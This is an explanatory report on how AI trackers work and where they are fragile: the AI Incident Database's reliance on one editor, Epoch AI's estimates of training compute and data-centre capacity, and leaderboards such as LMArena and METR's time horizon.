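Daniel Atherton, lead editor of the AI Incident Database, had submitted 3,336 reports by spring 2026, according to the leaderboard on the database's *About* page. That is 57% of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted at about the same time. Khoa Lam, a former data editor, came second among named contributors with 417, and anonymous contributors sent 934. The other 121 named contributors sent 1,179, an average of fewer than ten each. The average of 40 for all named contributors therefore overstates what a typical one submits.

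The leaderboard also credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, about 62% of the 1,460 incidents that AIID held that spring.

These figures cover only who submitted the reports. An editor must also review other people's submissions, and the page names just two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor. McGregor founded AIID, runs the organisation behind it and holds research posts elsewhere. The credits of his talk at a US government workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), list Atherton as the entire editing team. The software team is larger, with four engineers listed on the *About* page.

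The same page lists eight researchers at Georgetown University and the University of California, Irvine, who have collected "a large number of incidents that are pending ingestion". The list is undated and may be old. If it is still accurate, AIID has a large backlog of incidents that its editors have not had time to add.

### What the quarterly count measures

Atherton's regular roundups give the range of incident numbers that AIID added in each period. The last row below runs to mid-November, when Incident 1828 appeared on the front page of the AI Incident Database. (This puts the database's size nearer 1,830 than 1,780.)

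| Period | New incident numbers | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 1.1 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 1.2 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 1.2 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 1.6 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | at least 210 | 2.0 |

The pace nearly doubled in about a year. AI incidents may well have become more common over that time, but the table is weak evidence of that because many of the new entries describe old events.

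AIID records a date for most incidents, so readers can separate new incidents from older ones that were added late. Of the 108 incidents in Atherton's roundup for November to January, 62 took place in those three months, 45 took place earlier (one of them in 2020), and one has no date. Of the 148 in the roundup for May to July, at least 78 took place before May, so at most 70 took place during the quarter. AIID added 40 more incidents in the later quarter than in the earlier one, but a rise in new incidents can account for at most eight of them.

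Atherton warns readers that the clusters in the May to July batch "partly reflect what was researched and processed" in that period. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press and worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and six of those events date from 2025. According to his roundup for the previous quarter, similar searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites turned up four misleading Croatian videos from 2023 and 2024.

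Searches like these improve AIID's coverage, since few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have heard of the events. They also make comparisons between countries unreliable. AIID might list more election deepfakes in Kosovo than in a neighbouring country only because Atherton looked for them in Kosovo.

As long as AIID has a backlog, the number of incidents it adds depends mainly on how many hours its editors work. If they caught up, the count would follow published events more closely.

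### How one departure would look in the data

Suppose a tracker's main editor records 6% of all incidents and everyone else records another 4%, while the number of real incidents grows by 10% each quarter. The editor leaves after the second quarter. A successor starts in the fifth, works at the same pace, and also adds half of the incidents the first editor would have recorded in the third and fourth quarters. All the figures are invented.

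| Quarter | Real incidents | Added by main editor | Added by everyone else | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 66 | 44 | 110 |
| 3 | 1,210 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 4 | 1,331 | 0 | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | 1,464 | 88, plus 76 old incidents | 59 | 223 |

The recorded total falls by 56% in the third quarter and more than quadruples in the fifth, although real incidents rise by only 10% in each. A reader who knew nothing about the staff might attribute the fall to a new safety law and the rise to a new AI model.

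Plotting incidents by the date they happened would help somewhat, because it would move the 76 old incidents back to the third and fourth quarters. Those quarters would still show too few incidents, because the successor never added the other half.

The column for everyone else shows the right trend throughout. An analyst can therefore keep departures from distorting the trend by counting only entries from people who contributed during the whole period. AIID credits reports to their submitters, so its users could try this, but few contributors other than Atherton have submitted enough reports for a reliable trend.

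Losing an editor could affect AIID even more than the invented tracker, because AIID's editors also have to approve other people's submissions. If the editors left, public reports would pile up in the queue, and the number of new incidents added could drop to almost nothing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker reuses AIID's data, so it would show the same drop, which would look like independent confirmation.

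The AI Incident Database (AIID) has already been through several changes of staff. Its *Blog* page shows that Janet Schwartz and Khoa Lam wrote its roundups until July 2023. No roundup covers the second half of that year. Schwartz wrote two more in early 2024, and Atherton has written all of them since the March 2024 edition, at first monthly, then mostly every two months, and now every quarter. A gap in the newsletter doesn't prove that the editors stopped adding incidents. But AIID's intake did drop in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, which made it look as if there were fewer incidents.

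### How long volunteers stay on other projects

Most volunteer projects depend on a small share of their members. In *Crowd Science User Contribution Patterns and Their Implications* (2015), Sauermann and Franzoni studied seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify images and other scientific data. About 100,000 people contributed roughly 130,000 hours in the projects' first 180 days. The most active 10% made almost 80% of the classifications on average, and most participants worked on a project for a single day.

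Contributions to AIID are far more concentrated. Its two most active named contributors, under 2% of the total, sent 76% of the reports from named people.

Zooniverse projects also cope better when someone leaves. At Snapshot Serengeti, which runs on Zooniverse, an average of 27 people looked at each image, so losing any one of them would hardly matter. The volunteers are interchangeable because the task takes minutes to learn. AIID's editors make much harder judgements about each report, so a good editor is difficult to replace.

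Projects can also drive newcomers away. English Wikipedia had more than 51,000 active editors at its peak in 2007 and about 31,000 in mid-2013, according to *MIT Technology Review*. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues linked the decline to how Wikipedia treated new editors. Experienced editors had built rules and software to fight vandalism, and they increasingly used these to undo the first edits of well-meaning beginners, who then became less likely to stay.

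Strict checks keep bad entries out of incident trackers, but they may also discourage people who could have become the next editors. AIID invites people to submit an event even if they are unsure that it qualifies, which is welcoming but gives two editors more to review.

Many volunteer records never collect more than a few entries. In 2012 Internews, a media non-profit, published a study of more than 12,000 maps on Crowdmap, a free service for plotting reports from the public during elections, disasters and other events. It found that 93% of the maps had fewer than ten reports. Some were only tests and others covered a short crisis, so this isn't a failure rate, but it does show that setting up a public reporting form is much easier than getting people to use it. By this standard AIID, with eight years of work behind it, is a rare success.

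### How AIID pays for the work

The 2023 figures for AIID's parent organisation don't show whether AIID paid its editors. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a summary of the parent's tax filings, lists no revenue, expenses or employees for that year. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, the organisation's filing states that the Players Philanthropy Fund reports all of its expenses. The fund is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money for a smaller project, so AIID's costs appear in the fund's accounts.

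Two grants for maintaining the database are on record. The Waking Up Foundation gave $550,000, which Granted AI dates to 2022, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risks, recommended $100,000. If a full-time editor cost $100,000 a year, the two grants would pay for one editor for six and a half years, with nothing left for servers or software.

Hosting has also become more expensive. In its January 2026 post on funding, the AI Incident Database reported that traffic had exceeded its servers' free capacity in December. In November alone, users had downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database. McGregor, who wrote the post, suspected that some of these users were AI agents. Heavy use shows that people value the data, but it adds to AIID's costs without bringing in money.

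McGregor considers philanthropy a poor fit for long-term maintenance because a database needs money every year, even when it has nothing new to show. He is instead seeking sponsors among companies that help other businesses manage risk and comply with rules. Sponsors in the one-year trial, led by the company Trustible, get early access to incident data and "direct input into the development of the database".

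This arrangement could give AIID a steadier income, but it creates a possible conflict of interest. Companies that sell protection against AI incidents benefit if incidents seem common, and they may want more detail on the kinds their products address. There is no evidence that a sponsor has influenced any entry. AIID could make this easier to verify by publishing sponsors' requests and its editors' decisions.

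*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes the original plan of AIID's founders for a network in which companies and governments would collect incidents and exchange their data. After eight years, the network has not developed as they hoped. Companies worry that a written record of harm could help people sue them, and governments find it politically difficult to collect data that could increase the liability of powerful firms. If AIID's editors stopped work, no network of partners would be ready to continue it.

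### AI trackers that stalled or closed

Several trackers of AI capabilities have ended, for different reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit, launched a project in 2017 that collected AI systems' results on standard tests. Peter Eckersley, who led the project, moved to the Partnership on AI in 2018, and the project stalled.

Some of EFF's data remained available through Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their software and ranked their test results. Anyone could add a result. The small team behind the site joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2019. In July 2025 Meta closed the site with little public explanation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, launched a page of trending papers as a successor, but it does not replace the old site's thousands of results tables.

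A few months earlier, in March 2025, Hugging Face had retired its own tracker, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on more than 13,000 downloadable models. The team closed it because the tests were becoming obsolete, and said that keeping it open could encourage developers to improve their models in irrelevant ways.

Of these three, only EFF's project seems to have suffered because someone left. Meta decided to end Papers with Code, so more volunteers would not have saved it. The Open LLM Leaderboard's team had a good reason to stop, and a planned ending with an explanation, like that of the volunteer COVID Tracking Project in 2021, does little harm to the record.

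A tracker that slowly declines is more likely to mislead people than one that closes, because users of a closed site know they need another source. If a tracker stays online but nobody updates it, the last part of its chart can look as if progress has levelled off or incidents have become rarer. A tracker could prevent this by displaying the date of its last full review and the number of people currently working on it.

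### What could make trackers less fragile

Paying editors is the most direct remedy, because paid staff can commit to regular hours and to dull tasks such as merging duplicates. But it costs money every year and gives the funder some influence over priorities, and a single paid editor can still resign. For AIID, splitting the work between two editors would improve continuity more than doubling one editor's hours, even if total output stayed the same. The two could also classify some of the same reports, which would show how much the entries depend on personal judgement.

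A host institution can supply engineers, servers and legal advice. AIID, for example, gets its engineers from the Digital Safety Research Institute. But a host can also lose interest, as Meta apparently did with Papers with Code. A tracker is safer if a separate organisation owns its name and data, as the Responsible AI Collaborative does for AIID, because the tracker can then move if its host withdraws.

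Open data and open software let other people preserve a tracker's existing work if it closes. Anyone can download the complete AIID database, and according to its *Contact and Follow* page, its software has an MIT licence, which allows other people to reuse and change it. Papers with Code had also published its data for download, so copies survived the closure. But someone would still have to find, check and write up every new incident, and two groups that each continued their own copy could end up with different totals under similar names. An organisation that publishes its data also gives up a possible source of income, and providing the downloads costs AIID money.

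Atherton and McGregor published the second version of their editorial guide on 1 October 2026. It should help a successor make the same decisions and keep the data more consistent, although no guide can pass on eight years of experience with borderline cases. New editors could test themselves by classifying a sample of old reports and comparing their decisions with Atherton's. Writing and updating the guide also takes time that the two could have spent on new incidents.

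Automated intake does the most to reduce the need for volunteers. The OECD's monitor, AIM, listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, and the total grew by more than 1,900 over the next 11 weeks. However, automated intake also brings in duplicates and general stories.

Automation also replaces dependence on an editor with dependence on suppliers. AIM gets its articles from the company Event Registry and processes them on Microsoft's cloud service. If Event Registry dropped a group of newspapers, or the OECD switched to a stricter LLM, the count could fall as suddenly as if an editor had left. The OECD could measure the effect of a new LLM by running the old and new versions on the same articles for a month. Measuring the effect of a new editor is much harder, because the departing editor would have to stay and work alongside the successor.

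In a mixed system, software could find articles and group those about the same event, and people would make the final decisions. This would save AIID's editors time, but they would need to use some of it for their own searches. Atherton found the Kosovo incidents because he noticed a few reports and wondered what had happened earlier. A news feed that covers the local press poorly would have missed most of them.

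## Recording model releases, training compute and data centres

A new AI model is usually easier to notice than the Kosovo deepfakes were, but developers are much less open about how they made it. They often keep secret its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, and both the European Union and California use it to decide which models are subject to extra rules.

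Epoch AI's model database and its separate data-centre database show how much of this outsiders can work out for themselves.

### How Epoch AI finds and checks models

A model can enter the database if reliable documents show that it exists and matters to the field, it learns from data, and someone has trained it. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, staff then mark a model as notable if it has over 5,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is higher), has over a million monthly users, or was the best at some worthwhile task when it appeared. Staff can also choose models for their historical importance or at their own discretion. In Epoch AI's *Records*, 1,128 of the 3,731 models are notable.

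Epoch AI's published rules are not fully consistent. Its introduction to the same database sets the citation requirement at 1,000 instead of 5,000. The introduction also defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute at release, while the guide to the database's fields defines them as the top five. Anyone counting frontier models has to check which definition the data follow.

An automated web search looks for new models every week, and staff add others from news coverage, company announcements, test results and academic papers. The most prominent models usually appear within days or weeks, but less prominent ones can take months.

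The database has notes on how staff reached many of its figures, so readers can often repeat the calculation, and anyone can report a mistake by email. Staff use an LLM to fill in one technical field, the number format used in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the LLM's error rate as 4% on a test set of 192 models. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the model database lists changes to the documentation but not to individual estimates, so a reader would have to compare old and new downloads to find out which estimates staff have corrected.

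Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018 and sparse for anything before 2010. The number of notable models is also a poor guide to the total number of smaller ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ operations (1 followed by 23 zeros), only 156 of them notable.

Epoch AI's staff find Chinese models harder to discover because the evidence may be on Chinese-language websites. Epoch AI has made a special effort to find them, and it believes the remaining gaps among the largest models are limited. For its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, staff also checked two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models. This check would find models that had been tested publicly, but not those that a company had used only in its own products.

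Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, uses this database and warns that it is "not a census". The chapter counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, based on a copy of the database made on 12 February 2026. Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59 and 35 without explaining the difference, but late additions to the database could account for it. The chapter also reports fewer notable models in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98), a finding that a handful of late additions could reverse.

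### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is:

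compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula uses only that smaller number. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁴. An outsider who knew only the total would get 5.4 × 10²⁵, which is 15 times too high.

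The second method uses the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Utilisation in large training runs is typically between 30% and 50%, which gives a range of 4.7 to 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations for this example.

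Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has enough information, because the second usually requires guessing utilisation. The database records utilisation for only 63 of its 3,731 models.

If a developer publishes enough details, researchers can check each method against the other. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI combined the published number of chip-hours with an assumed utilisation of 40% and got 7.7 × 10²³ operations. The formula based on parameters and tokens gave 8.4 × 10²³, which is 9% more. This close agreement depends partly on the assumed utilisation, since 30% would have given 5.8 × 10²³ and 50% would have given 9.7 × 10²³.

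### Estimates without the developer's figures

Stanford HAI reports that several of the most compute-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have no published parameter count, dataset size or training time. The database as a whole has a parameter count for 64% of models, training compute for 38%, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. These shares cover all years and include many minor models, so they don't measure how secretive developers are today.

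When neither formula is usable, Epoch AI can estimate a new model's training compute from its test scores. Staff fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, using models whose compute they know, and read off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores.

Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, leaving each model's true figure out of the calculation. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Some estimates put models above the EU's regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations when their true compute was below it. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵. For a Llama 3 model that had used 6.3 × 10²⁴, the estimate was 2.0 × 10²⁵.

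The method also becomes less reliable as developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, because it overestimates the compute used to train new, efficient models. Staff don't use it for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering. These estimates can't serve as evidence that more compute leads to better scores, because the method assumes that it does.

The same organisation's list of models above 10²⁵ operations, which dates from about mid-2025, shows the effect of missing information. Of the estimates for its 33 models, nine are rated high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Only one, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer. Staff could not confidently rule out that another 22 models exceeded the threshold. If all 33 entries were correct, the true number could therefore have been as high as 55, or higher if staff had missed any models.

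Judgement can also determine which side of the threshold a model falls on. The company Inflection said its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which had used 10²⁵ operations, so Epoch AI's staff assumed the newer model had used at least as much and added it to the list. The assumption is reasonable, but the newer model could have been more efficient.

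New evidence about hardware can change an estimate considerably. The mid-2025 list gave a figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, based on test scores. For an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company had used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common number format. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the earlier figure, and the high ends give 5.7 × 10²⁶. All but the lowest plausible values would put GPT-4.5 above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whereas the estimate from test scores was clearly below it.

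### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. The list does not have to include each model's training compute, so the public may not learn how large the training runs were.

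California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't create a public register of these models or require developers to notify the state when a model passes the threshold. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, but the report doesn't have to state the training compute. Readers can take a report as a sign that the model used more than 10²⁶ operations, though a developer might also publish one voluntarily for a smaller model.

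Outside estimates are often too rough to show whether a model is above a threshold. The 20,000-chip example has a range of 4.7 to 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. If the same chips ran for 150 days, the range would be 7.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶, and an outsider could not tell whether the model was above California's threshold. Epoch AI had this problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it thought had probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

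These examples assume that the number of chips and the training time are known. In practice they may be uncertain too, so Epoch AI labels its records with one of three confidence levels, each with a 90% confidence interval. The table shows these intervals for an estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁵.

| Label | Possible error | Range | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Very likely | Unclear |
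| Likely | 10 times | 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | Unclear | Unclear |
| Speculative | 31 times | 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ | Unclear | Unclear |

Even an exact estimate of the training run might not match the legal figure, because the EU's total includes computation that neither formula covers, such as that used by a developer to generate artificial training data.

This uncertainty doesn't prevent developers from following the law, because they know how much compute they used. But it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a developer has failed to notify the Commission, unless the model is far above the threshold.

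### Tracking data centres from satellite images

A large data centre is much easier to observe than a training run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how staff find the sites and estimate what is inside:

1. They look for sites in news stories, company announcements, social media posts and satellite images. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, staff searched images of the area and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.
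2. They estimate the power supply to the chips from the cooling equipment, since the chips' electricity ends up as heat. A statistical model converts features such as the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity.
3. They compare the result with other evidence. Construction permits may list backup generators, for instance, and companies sometimes announce how much power a site uses.
4. They estimate the number of chips from the power, usually by assuming that the owner installed the types it had recently bought.

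Official documents have confirmed some of the results. Staff counted seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Compared with less direct evidence, such as power estimates based on the number of chips, the cooling model's results were 77% to 118% of the reference value. But staff had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so it may be less accurate at new sites. It is also very inaccurate if they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size.

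Epoch AI's *Changelog* for data centres shows that staff had expected the OpenAI Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to reach 600 MW on 1 April 2026. A post by Oracle then implied that only 200 MW was operating on 22 April, or about 300 MW including cooling and other equipment, so the estimate was at least twice the actual capacity. Staff moved the 600 MW date to late May and the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the site reaching its full projected capacity of 824 MW on 1 November, in line with the revised date, but this entry comes from Epoch AI's own dataset and isn't separate confirmation from Oracle or OpenAI.

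Estimates of computing capacity are less certain than estimates of power, because satellite images cannot show which chips are inside a building. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, by 45%, from the equivalent of 97,000 H100 chips to 53,000. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Staff had revised their estimate of the chip mix to include far fewer of Huawei's Ascend 910C and more of several other types. A week earlier, they had cut the projected capacity of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39%, also with a revised chip mix.

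Sometimes only an insider can correct a mistake. Epoch AI staff had assumed that several buildings at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio contained AI chips. After an industry expert who knew the project told them otherwise, they reduced their estimate of the site's planned capacity from the equivalent of 1.2 million H100 chips to 1.0 million.

Unlike the model database, the data-centre database has a public log of changes to individual estimates, which makes it easier to judge how reliable they are. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, notes that the published method still does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so another group might struggle to reproduce the results. A competing model from the company SemiAnalysis is even harder to check because it is available only to paying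 customers.

The data-centre database also has an estimate of the total it is trying to cover, which AI incident trackers lack. Chip makers' sales give a rough figure for the world's AI computing capacity, and staff can compare this with the capacity at the sites they have found. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the total is itself an estimate. 404 Media reported coverage of about 15% in November 2025, so much of the growth in recorded capacity since then must come from finding more sites rather than from new construction. Small data centres and those in countries that publish few permits are the most likely to be missing.

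### Models that companies never reveal

None of these methods can reliably detect a model that a company trains and keeps secret. Epoch AI says its dataset excludes models that developers have never publicly revealed, but it thinks the public probably knows about the largest models at any given time. The dataset can include an unreleased model if its developer has announced it. The mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ operations includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training.

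Even when a company eventually releases a model, outsiders may learn about it late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A complete list of public models would not have included it during those seven months.

The public may no longer know about the largest models. A summary of Epoch AI's work, which mentions a tool launched in September 2026, still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Perhaps nobody updated that part of the summary, or nobody outside the companies had enough information to estimate a larger run. It is less plausible that no company had trained a larger model in more than a year, because, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre had been doubling every seven months.

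Data centres show what companies could have trained, but not what they did. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. The same chips could instead train one much larger model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions. Outsiders may not know which company is using the chips, because developers often rent capacity under secret agreements.

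Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) narrows this gap by estimating how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses for research, training and serving customers. A large total could show that a developer had enough capacity for a bigger model than any it had announced, but not that such a model existed.

Estimates for a released model also leave out most of the work that led to it. When Epoch AI compares the training compute of OpenAI's models, it counts only the final training run, not experiments. It thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

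The public learns little more from the laws. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. California's SB 53 also covers developers that do not release their models. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. But the law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so independent trackers cannot use them to identify unreleased models.

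## Measuring from outside what new models can do

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it directly instead of inferring its abilities from chips and cooling towers. Some trackers ask the public to vote on the model's answers. Others run it through standard tests or give it tasks that take skilled people hours. Each method gives a model a single score, and different methods sometimes rank different models first.

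### How votes become a score on LMArena

LMArena's leaderboard, originally known as Chatbot Arena, turns visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method that sports statisticians also use. On LMArena's scale, the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

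If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes between them. LMArena does this calculation in reverse, looking for the scores that best fit the votes. If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the software puts A 100 points ahead. If B also wins 64% of its votes against C, then C gets 1,100 points, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% against C, even if nobody has compared them.

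That prediction can fail if the models have different strengths. Model A may write better code and model C better poems, so the result depends on what visitors ask. Votes also measure preference rather than accuracy. A visitor who doesn't know the answer may prefer a confident wrong reply to a hesitant correct one.

### Choosing the best of many private tests

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model anonymously on the site and published only the best one's score. Meta privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard, and Google tested ten.

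Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects that this difference is within the margin of error, about 20 points for each copy. That is correct, but it also means that a 17-point gap is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

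With margins of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 20 points too high on average. That could move the model up several places, although a model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of votes.

The researchers' simulation suggested larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades to zero as new visitors vote. That estimate is plausible if the versions' scores differ only by luck, since a simple calculation with 3,000 votes per version gives about 14 points.

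New votes don't remove the advantage if the versions really differ. A developer can keep the one that visitors like best, which may not be the best at anything else. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers find their strongest models. But when Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on LMArena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits for other tasks. LMArena replied that the experiment did not measure human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge. The result is still concerning because ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with LMArena's.

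The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer test as many versions as the site has capacity for. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew about the option.

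If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, which would let readers see how many versions the developer had tested to get its best score.

### Combining tests into one index

A benchmark is a standard test, usually with fixed questions and known answers, so its results don't depend on voters' tastes. But each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and stops distinguishing the best models once they all get nearly everything right. Trackers therefore combine several benchmarks into an index.

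Artificial Analysis measures new models with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results. The company changes the benchmarks between versions, so old and new scores may not be comparable. It also has a Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. SemiAnalysis instead set the best result of each period at 100. On that scale, a score of 90 means a model was close to the best of its time, but a 90 from 2023 represents very different abilities from a 90 from 2026.

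A simple average also misleads if models have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark as well as the ability of each model:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, s measures how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. If s is 0.1 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, a model with an ability of 150 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one, an average of 50%. An equally able model tested only on the harder benchmark would average 27%, but the index would rate both models at 150. The calculation closely resembles LMArena's, with benchmarks in place of rival models.

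The index assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's scores. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at reading images can get the same rating as one that is fairly good at both, so a customer who needs images read could not tell from the rating which to choose.

### How the test setup changes a score

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it, including the instructions, the tools available, what the model can store between steps and how much computation it may use.

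ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the test's standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the 100% score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. A tracker could therefore put Astra about nine points behind Fable or give it a perfect score, depending on which result it copied.

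Astra's result with the standard setup allows fairer comparisons because every model gets the same help, though that help may suit some models better than others. Its result with the adapted setup is closer to what a skilled customer could achieve, but is comparable only with the results of other models that testers supported equally well.

Outside testers sometimes score a system that includes more than one model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "deployed systems with fallbacks". Some of the answers may therefore have come from another model.

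### METR's time horizon

METR runs a model on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people different lengths of time, and fits a curve to the results. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR reads two figures from the curve. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

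Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, and the 50% horizon is four hours. (The figures are invented.)

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This model's 80% horizon is only one hour. The 80% figure is therefore the better guide for someone who wants to delegate work without checking it, though even that may be too optimistic for tasks outside software or tasks without a clear test of success.

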